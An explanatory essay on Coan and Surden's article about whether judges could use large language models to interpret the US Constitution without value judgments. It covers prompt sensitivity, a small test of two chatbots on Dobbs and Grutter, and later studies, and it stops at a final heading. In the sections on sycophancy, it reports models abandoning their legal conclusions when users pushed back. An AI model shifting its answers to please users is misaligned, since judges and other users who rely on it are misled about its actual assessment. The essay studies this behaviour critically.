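# Coan and Surden on artificial intelligence and constitutional interpretation

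## What did Coan and Surden ask, and what background does the question need?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025), the American law professors Andrew Coan and Harry Surden ask whether judges could use large language models to interpret the US Constitution without making value judgments of their own. A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text that answers written requests in ordinary language. A value judgment, which Coan and Surden call "normative judgment", is a moral or political choice about what ought to be done. They conclude that LLMs can be very useful to courts but cannot remove such choices from hard constitutional cases. They argue that a judge who hands work to a model moves the choices to another stage or another person, and they call this the "law of conservation of judgment".

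Coan and Surden use "constitutional interpretation" broadly, to cover every technique courts use to settle what the Constitution means when deciding a case. Some scholars reserve the term for the search for the text's original meaning. Under that narrower definition, a machine that perfectly reported what a phrase meant in 1789 would have finished interpreting it, but its report might not be enough to decide a case.

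Coan holds a chair in constitutional law at the University of Arizona and writes on the Supreme Court, federalism and executive power. Surden teaches law at the University of Colorado, worked as a software engineer before he turned to law, and is associate director of CodeX, Stanford's center for legal informatics. They write for readers in both constitutional law and artificial intelligence, and explain the basics of each field.

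Coan announced the draft on November 14, 2024, in a post of the same title on the law blog Balkinization. A follow-up post there that month gave lay readers a short history of language models. On December 16, 2024, the policy site Lawfare published a condensed version, *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, in which Coan and Surden disclose that they used Claude to help cut about 70 pages down to an essay. They say people wrote all of the full article, which appeared in volume 96 of the University of Colorado Law Review in 2025. Its statements about what models can do date from mid-2024, when GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were among the best available.

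### Why the Constitution invites the hope of a neutral machine

The Constitution is old, and several of its most important guarantees use very general words, such as "due process of law" or "cruel and unusual punishments". Courts have responded to its age in different ways. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall upheld a national bank, reasoning that a constitution meant to last for ages must leave the government room to meet unforeseen crises. In *Trop v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court read the ban on cruel and unusual punishments in light of "evolving standards of decency". More recently, in cases on guns and abortion, the Court has relied on history and tradition instead.

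The Constitution is also very hard to amend. Two-thirds of both houses of Congress must propose a change and three-quarters of the states must ratify it, and few national constitutions are harder to revise. Coan and Surden point out that if amendment were effortless, it would not matter how judges read the text, since the public could reverse any decision it disliked. In practice, a constitutional ruling by the Supreme Court stands until the Court overrules it or an amendment passes.

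Federal judges, whom presidents appoint for life, make these rulings. The Constitution does not expressly give them the power to strike down laws, though nobody now seriously disputes that they have it. This raises the question of why unelected judges should overrule elected officials based on vague words, when the justices disagree along much the same political lines as everyone else. The legal scholar Alexander Bickel gave this worry its standard name, the "counter-majoritarian difficulty." Using a machine to interpret the Constitution is attractive because the worry would largely go away if interpretation were a technical exercise with checkable answers.

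In the federal trial courts, and often in the appeals courts, constitutional questions usually have answers clear enough that judges of any mainstream school of interpretation would agree on them. The disagreement is over the cases that reach the Supreme Court, where both sides nearly always have plausible legal arguments.

### Originalism, living constitutionalism and the two labels behind them

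Originalism is the view that judges should follow the meaning the constitutional text had for the public when it was adopted. Historically, its most influential defense, associated with Antonin Scalia and Robert Bork, is that judges have no democratic authority to impose their own moral and political values, and that a fixed historical meaning keeps them from doing so. Originalists concede that this meaning constrains judges only partly. The historical evidence may be thin, the words may have been vague from the start, and applying even a clear meaning to a technology the founders never imagined can take judgment.

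Living constitutionalism is a family of views that allow constitutional meaning to develop and accept some moral and political judgment by judges. Its defenders doubt that judges can avoid such judgment. They point to studies that find a strong correlation between judges' votes and their ideology, and they argue that original meaning often gives no definite answer in hard cases. They also argue that choosing a method of interpretation is itself a moral and political choice, so even originalists who try to keep their own values out of their decisions have made one. They doubt that judges should avoid such judgment even if they could. David Strauss, a leading defender of living constitutionalism, observes that Americans would never let the voters of Norway or Canada settle American constitutional disputes, though those voters have far more in common with today's Americans than the eighteenth-century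 framers do.

Coan and Surden place both camps on a wider spectrum between formalism and realism. They use "formalism" for the tendency to stress that law settles cases, and "realism" for the tendency to stress that it often does not and that judges must choose. Originalism is the most prominent formalist approach to the Constitution, but not the only one. The nineteenth-century scholar James Bradley Thayer wanted judges to uphold a statute unless it was indisputably unconstitutional, which also limits their discretion, but in a quite different way.

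Not all originalists defend originalism as a way to constrain judges, and Coan and Surden cite the legal scholar William Baude on how modern originalism has moved away from that argument. Someone who follows original meaning simply because they take it to be the law may welcome a better research tool, but a machine's lack of political opinions gives them no further reason to use one. Coan and Surden therefore confine themselves to originalists who do care about constraint. They infer from the logic of that position that these originalists should "presumably" regard a machine that found and applied original meaning with perfect accuracy as the ideal for human judges to imitate, and might even hand the job over to it.

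### Mechanical judging before language models

The hope that law could work without fallible judges goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham. In its strong nineteenth-century form, formalism held that judges only apply determinate rules to facts, without making choices of their own. The American jurist Roscoe Pound attacked this view as "mechanical jurisprudence" in a 1908 article of that name, and from the 1920s the legal realists developed this criticism into a movement. They argued that judges constantly fill gaps and choose among plausible readings. They considered even declining to intervene a policy choice, because it preserves the existing state of affairs.

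In a 1977 law review article, Anthony D'Amato applied the old idea to computers, asking whether they can and should replace judges. Coan and Surden cite him for the view that machines could do much of the work of judging. The programs of that period could not have done it because they ran on rules that experts wrote by hand, and those rules failed on exceptions and borderline facts, which make up most of what courts argue about.

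Corpus linguistics came closer to real use. It measures how often people used a term, and next to which other words, in a large body of text such as documents from the founding era. Supporters promised in 2016 that it would make originalism more accurate and more rigorously empirical. Coan and Surden find it sometimes informative but deny that it removes much choice. Someone still has to choose the documents, decide which uses are relevant, and turn a pattern of usage into a rule for a present-day dispute. A word count also doesn't interpret anything, whereas a language model at least appears to, since it answers constitutional questions posed in plain English with fluent, reasoned opinions. Coan and Surden therefore think the old argument needs to be revisited.

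### How a language model produces an answer

Developers train a model on billions of pages, including websites, books, statutes and court decisions. The model learns statistical patterns of language and much about the world from this text. It then generates an answer one word at a time, based on the prompt (the text the user supplies, including any documents) and the words it has already generated.

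After training on raw text, a model goes through fine-tuning, in which people write thousands of high-quality answers and further training pushes the model toward the style and quality of those answers. A related step, reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts the model toward the responses people prefer. Each company uses different examples and a somewhat different procedure, so two equally capable models can lean different ways on the same question. Companies also place hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. Some products also store facts about their users. Coan and Surden imagine an originalist judge whose chatbot has recorded that preference and from then on gives originalist analysis without being asked.

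The answers depend on wording because of the technique that made these systems work. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, a neural network design with a component called self-attention, which weighs each word of the prompt in light of the others. Self-attention lets a model distinguish the crane on a building site from the crane in a wetland. It also lets any word, or any uploaded brief, shift the result. Coan and Surden give the example of a judge who writes that the Court took an originalist approach in *Dobbs*, its 2022 abortion decision, and asks whether that approach was right. The word "originalist" may tilt the answer toward originalism even though the judge meant to question it.

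Finally, developers build randomness into a model's choice of words because varied output suits most users, who are drafting emails or looking for ideas. A model given the same question twice will usually phrase its answer differently and occasionally reach a different conclusion. Asking for an explanation is of limited help, because research that Coan and Surden cite found that models' explanations do not reliably reflect the process that produced the answer.

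### The naïve view, Unikowsky and Newsom

Coan and Surden argue against what they call the "naïve view", which holds that a court could give an advanced model the constitutional text, the precedents and the facts, and then rely on the result as more neutral and better informed than the opinion of an ideologically motivated human. They grant that few officials would put it so baldly, but report having met several judges, none with a technical background, whose opinions were close to it. These anecdotes are little evidence of how common the belief is.

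Of the people they name, Coan and Surden place Adam Unikowsky nearest to it. Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer and former Supreme Court clerk, argued in his newsletter in June 2024 that models could already decide cases and should. He had given Claude 3 Opus the briefs from that term's Supreme Court cases. *Claude 3 for SCOTUS?* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted his report that Claude's result matched the Court's in 27 of 37 cases and that it was "fully capable of acting as a Supreme Court Justice right now". In the other ten, he often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the Court's. The figure therefore measures agreement with nine particular justices, and Unikowsky judged the remaining cases by what persuaded him. Coan and Surden say that he isn't naïve and understands the models better than most lawyers do, but they think his enthusiasm needs a good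 deal of tempering.

Unikowsky has held to his view since. Ho and Martin (2026) recount in *An AI Playground for the Courts* that in July 2025 he had Claude Opus 4 answer the questions the justices had asked him in a real case, and concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate. During an oral argument in March 2026, Justice Samuel Alito asked Unikowsky whether the Court should ask Claude to decide the case, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

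Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit made a far more modest proposal. His court decided *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* in May 2024. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline, and the parties disputed whether this was "landscaping" under his insurance policy. Newsom consulted dictionaries but could not draw one common test from them. Partly as a joke, he had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. The answer covered both decorative and practical changes to land, which matched his own understanding of the word. The direct question of whether installing such a trampoline counts as landscaping produced a yes from ChatGPT and an answer from Google's Bard that it depended on the definition.

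None of this affected the outcome. The court ruled against Snell because he had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational equipment. Newsom wrote separately to suggest that judges consider models as one more source on ordinary meaning, beside dictionaries and the usual rules of construction, mainly because the models are trained on the everyday language of ordinary people. He conceded that they invent facts and may underrepresent people who write little online, and he rejected any move toward "robo judges". On reflection, he also thought that the general question about the word was the right one to ask and that asking about the trampoline was a mistake.

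Newsom (2024) returned to the subject that September in *United States v. Deleon*, where the phrase at issue was "physically restrained". He was unsettled to find that Claude gave slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, so he put the question ten times to each of three models, in a fresh chat each time. All thirty answers shared what he called a common core of tangible force, whether through bodily contact or some device. He came to see the variation at the edges as a virtue, since a street survey would produce a similar spread. That is reasonable, but the thirty similar answers show only that the models are consistent. Checking whether they match what ordinary speakers mean would take the kind of survey Newsom considers impractical for courts. In *Extraordinary Meaning*, a student note on the two concurrences, Miller (2025) builds on the common-core idea but considers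 widespread adoption undesirable for now because of practical problems with the models.

Both of Newsom's cases concerned words in current use. For older texts, the relevant meaning is the one the words had at adoption, and Newsom wished engineers could find a way to limit a query to a particular period. Coan and Surden reported the same weakness in mid-2024 models, which were poor at limiting an answer to, for example, what Congress's power over commerce meant in 1789. The models were worse at reconstructing the political and cultural setting that gave such words their meaning.

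## Why would using a language model not remove value choices from constitutional cases?

Coan and Surden base their main argument on hard constitutional cases, where the text, precedents and history support more than one result and a judge has to choose between them on moral or political grounds. They observe that virtually every mainstream theory of judging accepts that the law sometimes fails to settle a case. Better models may well learn to confine themselves to the language of 1789, but that would not remove the need to choose.

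To get an answer from a language model in a constitutional case, a judge has to pick a model, write a prompt and decide which documents to supply, and each of these decisions can affect the result. No prompt covers everything. If the judge does not specify whether the purpose of a clause can override its wording, or how much an old precedent should count, the model's training and design supply a default. The questions of value in the case are therefore still answered, some through the judge's wording and others through defaults the judge may never notice. The law of conservation of judgment describes this relocation of value choices.

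Coan and Surden separately argue that a judge must choose whether to use a language model and defend that choice by some standard of good judging. This would be true even of a perfect machine that needed no prompt. It is also true of dictionaries, law clerks and every other aid, so the argument gives no particular reason to avoid language models. Coan and Surden accept this. They expect models to do better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and ask only whether using a model can free anyone from having to make the judgment.

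### Two answers about the Third Amendment

The Third Amendment forbids the government to quarter soldiers in a private house in peacetime without the owner's consent. Courts rarely apply it and few people argue about it, so Coan and Surden could use it without provoking political loyalties. They asked two models whether it barred the governor of Colorado from quartering themselves in the user's house without permission.

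GPT-4o answered that the Third Amendment did not apply because a governor is not a soldier, though other laws would probably keep the governor out. Claude 3 Opus gave the opposite answer, extending the amendment to any agent of the government and citing the privacy of the home and the British Quartering Acts that provoked the amendment. GPT-4o took "soldier" literally, while Claude 3 Opus read the word in light of the amendment's purpose. The prompt did not specify which reading to prefer, whether the original or the present-day meaning governs, or whether a ruling's practical effects should count, and neither answer mentioned that there was a choice to make.

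Coan and Surden consider neither answer "incorrect" in any straightforward sense. That is a little generous to Claude, whose answer included the factual claim that the amendment "has been interpreted" to cover all government agents but cited no case. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from an error about precedent. One answer from each model also cannot show whether the models reliably differ or differed here by chance. The example does show that a fluent legal answer can settle a contested question of method with no sign that it has done so.

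Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe the same pattern well beyond constitutional law. "Ambiguity collapse" occurs when a term has several legitimate readings and a model settles on one, bypassing the arguments through which people usually work out what such terms mean. One resulting harm is "normative smuggling", in which the model's criteria replace the user's reasons and the result looks neutral. Another is that the power to settle meaning shifts from publicly accountable people, such as judges, to the companies that design and deploy models. The three authors acknowledge that people and institutions also collapse ambiguity all the time. They think models differ because so many people put their questions to the same few systems, users tend to treat the output as final, and there is usually no procedure for appeal. Their paper classifies risks but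 does not measure how often they occur.

### Loaded questions and the Clean Air Act

A judge who knows this might ask the model a narrower question and decide the rest of the case herself. Coan and Surden imagine a case about whether Congress had the power to pass the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. A justice asks ChatGPT whether the original meaning of the Constitution gave Congress a general power to deal with important national problems or only the powers the text expressly lists.

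The text lists powers, so the question favors the second option. But it leaves out a third reading, on which Congress has the listed powers and whatever they imply, understood broadly enough to achieve the purposes for which the national government was created. A law against air pollution is much more likely to be upheld under that reading. Another justice could slant the question the other way by asking whether Congress received the powers normally inherent in sovereign governments, as Alexander Hamilton argued when he was Treasury Secretary, and could add that many prominent opponents of ratification had read the Constitution the same way.

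These prompts are hypothetical, and how much such wording changes a real model's answers would have to be tested. The legal point holds whatever the size of the effect, because any wording reflects a view about which readings deserve consideration, and the parties are often fighting over that. Lawyers at the Supreme Court work hard on the phrasing of the "question presented" for the same reason, and the justices often write their own.

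### Burdens of persuasion and the standard of determinacy

Even a fair question leaves open how strong the evidence for an answer must be. Lawyers usually discuss such standards of proof when facts are disputed. Coan and Surden follow the legal scholar Gary Lawson, who argues that these standards are also unavoidable when questions of law are disputed.

The burden of persuasion determines who loses when the arguments are evenly balanced. If courts presume that statutes are valid, the challenger carries the burden, and if they presume liberty, the government does. The standard of proof sets how convincing that side's case must be, for example "more likely than not" or the more demanding "clear and convincing". The standard of determinacy sets how clear a meaning must be to settle a question. Coan and Surden find nothing close to a consensus on this last standard, even among people who share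 an interpretive approach. They cite the originalist scholar Lawrence Solum, who suggests that the share of the public at the time who recognized the meaning must reach a threshold somewhere between 60 and 90 percent.

Suppose perfect historical evidence showed that 70 percent of Americans in 1789 would have understood Congress's powers as too narrow for the Clean Air Act. If a court requires 60 percent agreement to establish original meaning, it strikes down the Act. If it requires 80 percent, original meaning doesn't settle the case, so the court turns to precedent or to the presumption that statutes are valid, and probably upholds the Act. More historical research can't settle which threshold to use, because the choice depends on how much doubt a court should tolerate before it overrides a legislature. This is the most persuasive part of Coan and Surden's case because it would hold no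 matter how much the models improved.

A model that gives a plain yes or no has applied some threshold for how strong the evidence must be, whether or not the user specified one. A judge could instead ask the model how strong the evidence is and apply her own threshold. That would make the threshold explicit, but she would still have to choose it.

### Asking the model to frame the question

Having the model frame the question too would leave the justices with choices to make. A court could upload the papers in which the parties argue over whether the Supreme Court should take the case, and have the model write the question presented. But someone has to write that request, which could be a single line or include detailed guidance drawn from the Court's own rules. The justices could ask the model which version is better and have it draft the longer one, but they would still have to word that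 request and decide whether to follow the advice.

Judges who use a language model also still have to make value choices about interpretive method. Coan and Surden distinguish "comprehensive" delegation, in which a judge asks a model to decide a case without naming a method, from "limited" delegation, in which the judge names one. A justice who tells a model to follow originalism must still choose how much to specify. Her prompt might be one sentence, or it might explain how original meaning differs from what the framers personally expected and how to treat technical terms, and she could attach a book by Antonin Scalia. If she asks the model to pick the version of originalism, she gives up much of the control that made limited delegation attractive.

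This regress shows that some human choice always remains, but not that the choice matters equally at every step. The prompt "Decide this case from the attached briefs" gives a judge much less room to steer the outcome than either of the Clean Air Act questions does. The model's defaults then determine what the prompt leaves open, and those defaults may be good or bad, but they don't reflect that judge's politics.

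Coan and Surden also argue that justices will be more willing to delegate to a model if they like the results it typically produces. If that tendency is strong enough, the justices' own values will shape even the decisions they formally hand over.

### What does "conservation" mean here?

Coan and Surden compare value judgment to matter or energy, whose total stays the same under the conservation laws of physics. In their view, people can shift, disperse or concentrate judgment, but when it is "squeezed out" of one part of the process, it "inevitably pops up somewhere else". In a footnote they call the analogy rough and suggestive, partly because nobody can readily quantify the judgment that different people exercise within a legal system.

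That concession in the footnote is important because, without a way to measure judgment, nobody can show that the total stays constant. The argument does support a weaker claim, that hard cases always involve some value judgment, but the total could still fall. A single public rule that fixed the standard of determinacy for every federal court would replace thousands of separate choices with one. Some value judgment would remain, but it would be odd to insist that there was as much as before.

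Coan and Surden sometimes write as if they had shown that using a language model would not even reduce value judgment. They call it illusory to hope to "eliminate, or at least reduce" such judgment by turning decisions over to a machine, but their evidence counts only against eliminating it. Originalists who care about constraining judges mostly want to reduce it, since they already concede that some will remain.

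There is also some doubt about whether the law conserves judgment or only the questions that call for it. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic decided how their models should read "soldier" in the Third Amendment. When a model's default settles such a point, a question of value is answered without anyone exercising judgment. Coan and Surden come close to the second reading when they write that "the questions themselves are unavoidable". That reading makes the thesis easier to defend but also more worrying, because the answer can be one that nobody has considered.

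Coan and Surden further limit their thesis by making an allowance for easy cases, where every mainstream school of interpretation leads to the same result and a model therefore has little value judgment to relocate. They think models might help resolve such cases and even sort them from the hard ones. Sorting them would require deciding how clear a case must be to count as easy, which again raises the question of what standard of determinacy to use.

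### The case for a machine judge

Some writers on the formalist side welcome the use of language models to decide cases. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy, Kieffaber imagines a new democratic country in 2030. People still write its laws, but a state-run language model called Judge.AI applies them, and the country has no case law, judges or lawyers. A citizen can type in what he plans to do and learn whether it is legal, and the model will rule the same way if the state later prosecutes him for it.

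Kieffaber addresses textualists, who hold that courts should apply the words of a law as written. He argues that their other stated goals, such as democracy and legitimacy, reduce to predictability, which is people's ability to tell from the written words how a court will rule. Judge.AI is more predictable than any human court, so he thinks a textualist who objects to it was never really a textualist. Any remaining objection would be moral, and in his view textualists should not raise moral objections. He limits the claim to textualism, as far as it can be separated from originalism, and sets aside arguments that rest only on the US Constitution.

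Showalter's *Mere Machines* (2026), an article in the SMU Law Review Forum, offers an originalist counterpart. The title comes from Thomas Jefferson, who argued in 1776 that judges are "mere machines". Showalter traces the same idea from Edward Coke and William Blackstone to Hamilton and John Marshall, and reads them all as teaching that judges find the law rather than choose it. He argues that if the Constitution gave federal courts the judicial power as the founders understood it, a machine that consistently reached correct decisions with well-reasoned opinions would be the founders' ideal judge. He considers later attacks on mechanical judging irrelevant because they cannot change what the founders believed.

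Showalter's argument offers a legal justification for delegation, which is that the Constitution itself calls for this kind of judging. Coan and Surden would reply that following the founders' conception of judging is another choice that needs a defense. They would also ask what a "correct" decision is when the original meaning was vague. Showalter warns that his claim is theoretical and rests on a hypothetical. That hypothetical assumes that correct answers exist for the machine to reach.

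Kieffaber goes further, stipulating that Judge.AI is perfectly neutral and perfectly accurate, and he tells readers not to fight the hypothetical. But he also has it work on the same principles as ChatGPT, whose answers depend on wording. The citizen describes his plan in his own words, and a prosecutor would later describe the same conduct differently. Those are two different prompts, and nothing guarantees that they will get the same answer.

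### Would one early, public choice be enough?

Both articles nevertheless point to a possibility that the conservation thesis does not rule out. If Congress passed a statute fixing the model version, the published prompt, the burden of persuasion and the standard of determinacy, elected officials would have made those value judgments in public, before anyone knew who the parties would be. No judge could then adjust them to help a favored side. An originalist who wants to constrain unelected judges could agree that the statute only moved those judgments from the courts to Congress, and reply that this was its purpose.

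Coan and Surden's article suggests several ways value choices would remain. A prompt written for all future cases has to be general, so it leaves gaps, and the model's defaults would fill them case by case without public debate. Coan and Surden doubted that the models of mid-2024 could follow dense instructions about interpretive method, and thought the models would resolve many fine points in a basically arbitrary way. Someone would also have to describe the facts and frame the issue in each new case. Congress would probably choose the model and the prompt partly for the results they produced.

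These are good reasons to expect that the early choice would be incomplete and political, but it could still constrain judges. Politicians choose many general rules for their expected results, and those rules still bind people in cases nobody foresaw. The conservation thesis cannot settle whether the statute would constrain judges more than the present system does.

A different objection is that nobody may know which rules to fix. *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) recounts how the legal scholar Aziz Huq examined the possible grounds for a right to a human decision and found none adequate. He proposed instead a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, named after the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imaginary ideal judge, Cox (2026) responds that this assumes we know what "better" means. Cox is writing about "normative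 uncertainty", or uncertainty about what one ought to do. It can remain after every fact is known, and even a judge deciding alone can have it.

Cox argues that it is irrational to follow the usual advice, which is to pick the most plausible theory of judging and program the machine to follow it. A judge might be 90 percent confident in a theory under which the defendant should win, but a ruling for the plaintiff would be only a minor mistake. The judge gives a 10 percent chance to a rival theory, under which a ruling for the defendant would be a huge mistake. A machine that follows only the first theory rules for the defendant every time, risking the huge mistake to avoid the minor one. If the minor mistake counted as 1 and the huge one as 100, the expected loss would be 0.9 for a ruling for the plaintiff and 10 for a ruling for the defendant. Cox cautions that rival theories may share no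 common scale, so this calculation is often impossible, and concedes that nobody has a general solution.

Cox thinks the useful question is how much to decide at once, which the article calls the "scope of choice". Giving a machine a fixed objective settles many cases in advance. That may suit self-driving cars, which have no time to deliberate. But courts exist partly to confront hard cases, and a new case can show that a principle everyone accepted was wrong. Cox is more hopeful about systems that remain uncertain about their goals and ask people questions. In court, such a system would return part of the choice to the judge, which the imagined statute was meant to prevent.

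An originalist who wants to constrain judges could also reply to Cox that someone has to decide how bad each possible mistake would be and how likely a rival theory is to be right. If judges decide this in each case, they regain the discretion that originalism was supposed to limit. The originalist may accept some bad results under a fixed rule to keep that discretion from judges. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much one trusts judges and how harmful the fixed rule's mistakes turn out to be.

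## What did the authors' test with two chatbots show, and what have later tests found?

Coan and Surden argue that the way a judge words a prompt can change how a model decides a constitutional case. They illustrated this with a small test based on two cases in which the Supreme Court had recently abandoned long-standing precedent. *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) ended the constitutional right to abortion, and *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ended race-based affirmative action in university admissions. Coan and Surden put the questions from both cases to ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and to Claude 3 Opus. Newer models have long since replaced both, so the answers show how models behaved in 2024.

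Each prompt told the model that it was a Supreme Court justice and asked for a three-page opinion based on the law as of June 1, 2022, before the Court decided either case. The abortion question was whether all bans on elective abortion before viability, the point at which a fetus could survive outside the womb, are unconstitutional. The admissions question was whether the Court should overrule *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003) and forbid universities to consider race, which that decision had allowed.

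The prompts differed in their instructions on interpretive method. One named no method, and another called for a liberal, living-constitutionalist approach like that of Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall. A short originalist prompt specified only a justice committed to "original-public-meaning originalism". A long originalist prompt specified the same kind of justice but added a paragraph of theory. Under that theory, original meaning is often indeterminate, and a meaning counts as determinate only if at least 75 percent of the public at the time would have recognized it. Questions without a determinate original meaning fall into the "construction zone", where the judge may consider precedent, constitutional structure, the competence of different institutions, prudence and moral reasoning.

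Are all bans on elective abortion before viability unconstitutional? ("Yes" is the answer that protects abortion rights.)

| Prompt | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No method named | Yes | Yes |
| Liberal living constitutionalism | Yes | Yes |
| Originalism, short description | No | No |
| Originalism, long description | Yes | Yes |

Should the Court overrule *Grutter* and forbid the use of race in admissions? ("Yes" is the answer against affirmative action.)

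| Prompt | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No method named | No | No |
| Liberal living constitutionalism | No | No |
| Originalism, short description | Yes | Yes |
| Originalism, long description | Yes | Yes |

The two models agreed on all eight combinations of prompt and question. Coan and Surden doubt that this was luck, and two fair coins would match eight times in a row only about once in 256 tries. The models may have agreed simply because their companies trained them on much the same public text. ChatGPT and Claude 3 Opus had, however, disagreed about the Third Amendment.

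Coan and Surden then gave each model standard counterarguments to each of its answers, and both models reversed themselves every time. They call the OpenAI model GPT-4o when reporting these reversals and GPT-4 elsewhere in their account of the test.

### A conflict between the text and the table

The published article contains incompatible results for the long originalist prompt. Coan and Surden write in the text that both models found the original meaning indeterminate on both questions and kept the existing precedents, but in their table, reproduced above, both models overrule *Grutter*. The appendix includes the prompts but not the opinions the models wrote, so readers cannot check which version is right.

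The discrepancy matters because Coan and Surden claim that "changing the prompt reliably changed the outcome". In both the text and the table, the short originalist prompt produced the opposite result from the liberal one on both questions. That is unsurprising, since a user who asks for an originalist instead of a liberal like Justice Brennan is asking for a different kind of judge. Comparing the two originalist prompts is more revealing, because two judges could each write one of them and sincerely report having told the model to follow originalism. If the text is right, the added detail changed the outcome on both questions, but if the table is right, it changed the outcome only on abortion, and "reliably" is too strong.

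The table's version would also suggest that the value choice came largely from the models' training and that the judge's careful wording made little difference. Coan and Surden were surprised that the short originalist prompt led both models to reject affirmative action, because, they say, scholars fairly strongly agree that it is consistent with the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment. They suggest that the models may have picked up a link between originalism and political conservatism from their training data. That explanation becomes more plausible if the models still overruled *Grutter* after the long prompt had given them a reason to keep it.

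### What the design can support

Coan and Surden describe the test as an illustration and warn against generalizing strongly from it. In a footnote they sketch a fuller experiment that would give the models both parties' briefs and run hundreds or thousands of queries at different "temperature" settings, which control how randomly the models choose words. It might also have the models write prompts and measure how much different formulations matter. They defend the simple version as closer to what a federal judge without technical training might try. That is a fair defense of the test as a demonstration, but it doesn't make the results more reliable.

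Coan and Surden report only one answer for each prompt and question, so readers cannot separate the effect of the wording from the models' ordinary randomness. Each prompt, as printed, also asked both questions together, so a model would have written its abortion opinion first, and that opinion could have influenced its admissions opinion.

The answers given without a method are also less informative than they look. Coan and Surden found it interesting that the models followed precedent in these answers, and they attribute this to the way the models predict text. But the prompt asked for an opinion based on the law as of June 2022, when the abortion precedents and *Grutter* still stood, so the models may just have followed that instruction.

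Another problem is that the Court had decided both cases before the test, so the models may have learned the outcomes in training. The short originalist answers match the Court's decisions in both cases. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), Zheng, Lee and colleagues gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 110 Supreme Court cases that each had one majority opinion and one dissent. With no judicial philosophy specified, the models gave the Court's answer 91 percent of the time on average, whereas always choosing the more common answer would have scored 57 percent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly recalling the decisions.

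They also tested whether describing a judge's philosophy changes the answer. Models scored each justice's past opinions on fourteen dimensions, such as whether law is inherently connected to morality, and the researchers combined the scores into a profile without the justice's name. The models sided with the dissent 9 percent of the time with no profile, 17 percent with the profile of the justice who wrote the majority opinion, and 41 percent with the dissenter's profile. Some of the increase therefore came from adding any profile, but most of it came from the profile's content.

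This is much better evidence that a stated philosophy can change outcomes than the 2024 test was. But even with the dissenter's profile, the models usually gave the Court's answer. The cases came from the Court's general docket, so the figures are not specific to constitutional law.

### Sycophancy or openness to argument?

Coan and Surden consider the reversals the most worrying result of their test. They interpret the reversals as sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer its user seems to want, and ask which of the two answers a judge should treat as the model's real conclusion. A judge could keep the first answer, or give the model only the counterarguments raised in the parties' briefs, but Coan and Surden find both solutions arbitrary.

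Good judges sometimes change position after hearing a good argument, though, and a model that could never be persuaded this way would be a poor adviser. The arguments in this test were serious. The abortion prompt pointed out that the Constitution never mentions abortion, that most states outlawed it when the country adopted the Fourteenth Amendment, and that lower courts had struggled to apply the existing test. The majority in *Dobbs* relied on much the same points.

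Some details favor the sycophancy reading. The models reversed both liberal and originalist answers. A model told to decide like Brennan and Marshall abandoned the abortion right, although both justices had joined *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that established it. The prompt also presented arguments for only one side and ended by telling the model to "rewrite your decision", which a model could easily treat as a request for the opposite answer. Coan and Surden had no control condition, such as asking the model to reconsider without giving it any argument.

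Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, ran a comparison that helps distinguish between the two explanations. They used 15 appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They did not select the cases for constitutional content. Twenty model set-ups decided the cases, some of them the same model with more or less computation allowed for reasoning. Each first decided a case from the facts and the legal question alone. The researchers then presented an argument for the opposite result, both in a fresh prompt with no trace of the model's earlier answer and as the user's reply to that answer. The second method is closer to what Coan and Surden did.

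| Model (higher reasoning setting) | Changed result, fresh prompt | Changed result, reply to its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 75% |
| Magistral Small | 86% | 92% |

If the quality of the argument explained the reversals, the two columns would be similar. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 they differ widely, and Suttle and Lillis attribute the gap to sycophancy that comes from training models to be helpful. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely changed their answers in either condition. The total reversal seen in 2024 is therefore not inevitable in language models, but it persisted in some 2025 models and varied greatly by company.

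Courts normally hear both sides, so Suttle and Lillis also had their judge models read two opposing arguments. Four models of differing skill, including some of the judges, wrote the arguments, with sides assigned at random. Suttle and Lillis measured persuadability by how far an advocate's win rate departs from one half. If two advocates meet *n* times and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of those cases, the score is |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*. The score is 0.25 if one advocate wins 75 percent of the cases, and zero if the judge is unaffected by who argues.

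Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the scores ran from 0.08 to 0.20, meaning the stronger advocate won 58 to 70 percent of the time. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time, depending on the judge model. All of the judges were models, so the results do not show whether human judges are harder to sway. It is also unclear whether the models were responding to better legal reasoning. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of the arguments and agreed on only 100, and neither ranked GPT-4o last, though the judge models consistently found it the least persuasive.

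Giving a model both sides' arguments largely removes the pull toward a single user's position, but the order of the arguments can then affect the outcome. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, the winner changed in 11 to 58 percent of trials. The large commercial models had the lowest rates, at 11 to 18 percent. These models were considerably steadier when asked the question repeatedly without arguments, giving their most common answer 89 to 97 percent of the time. Coan and Surden's fuller experiment would supply both briefs, and a court that did the same would still have to decide which brief to put first.

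### Changing the wording but not the law
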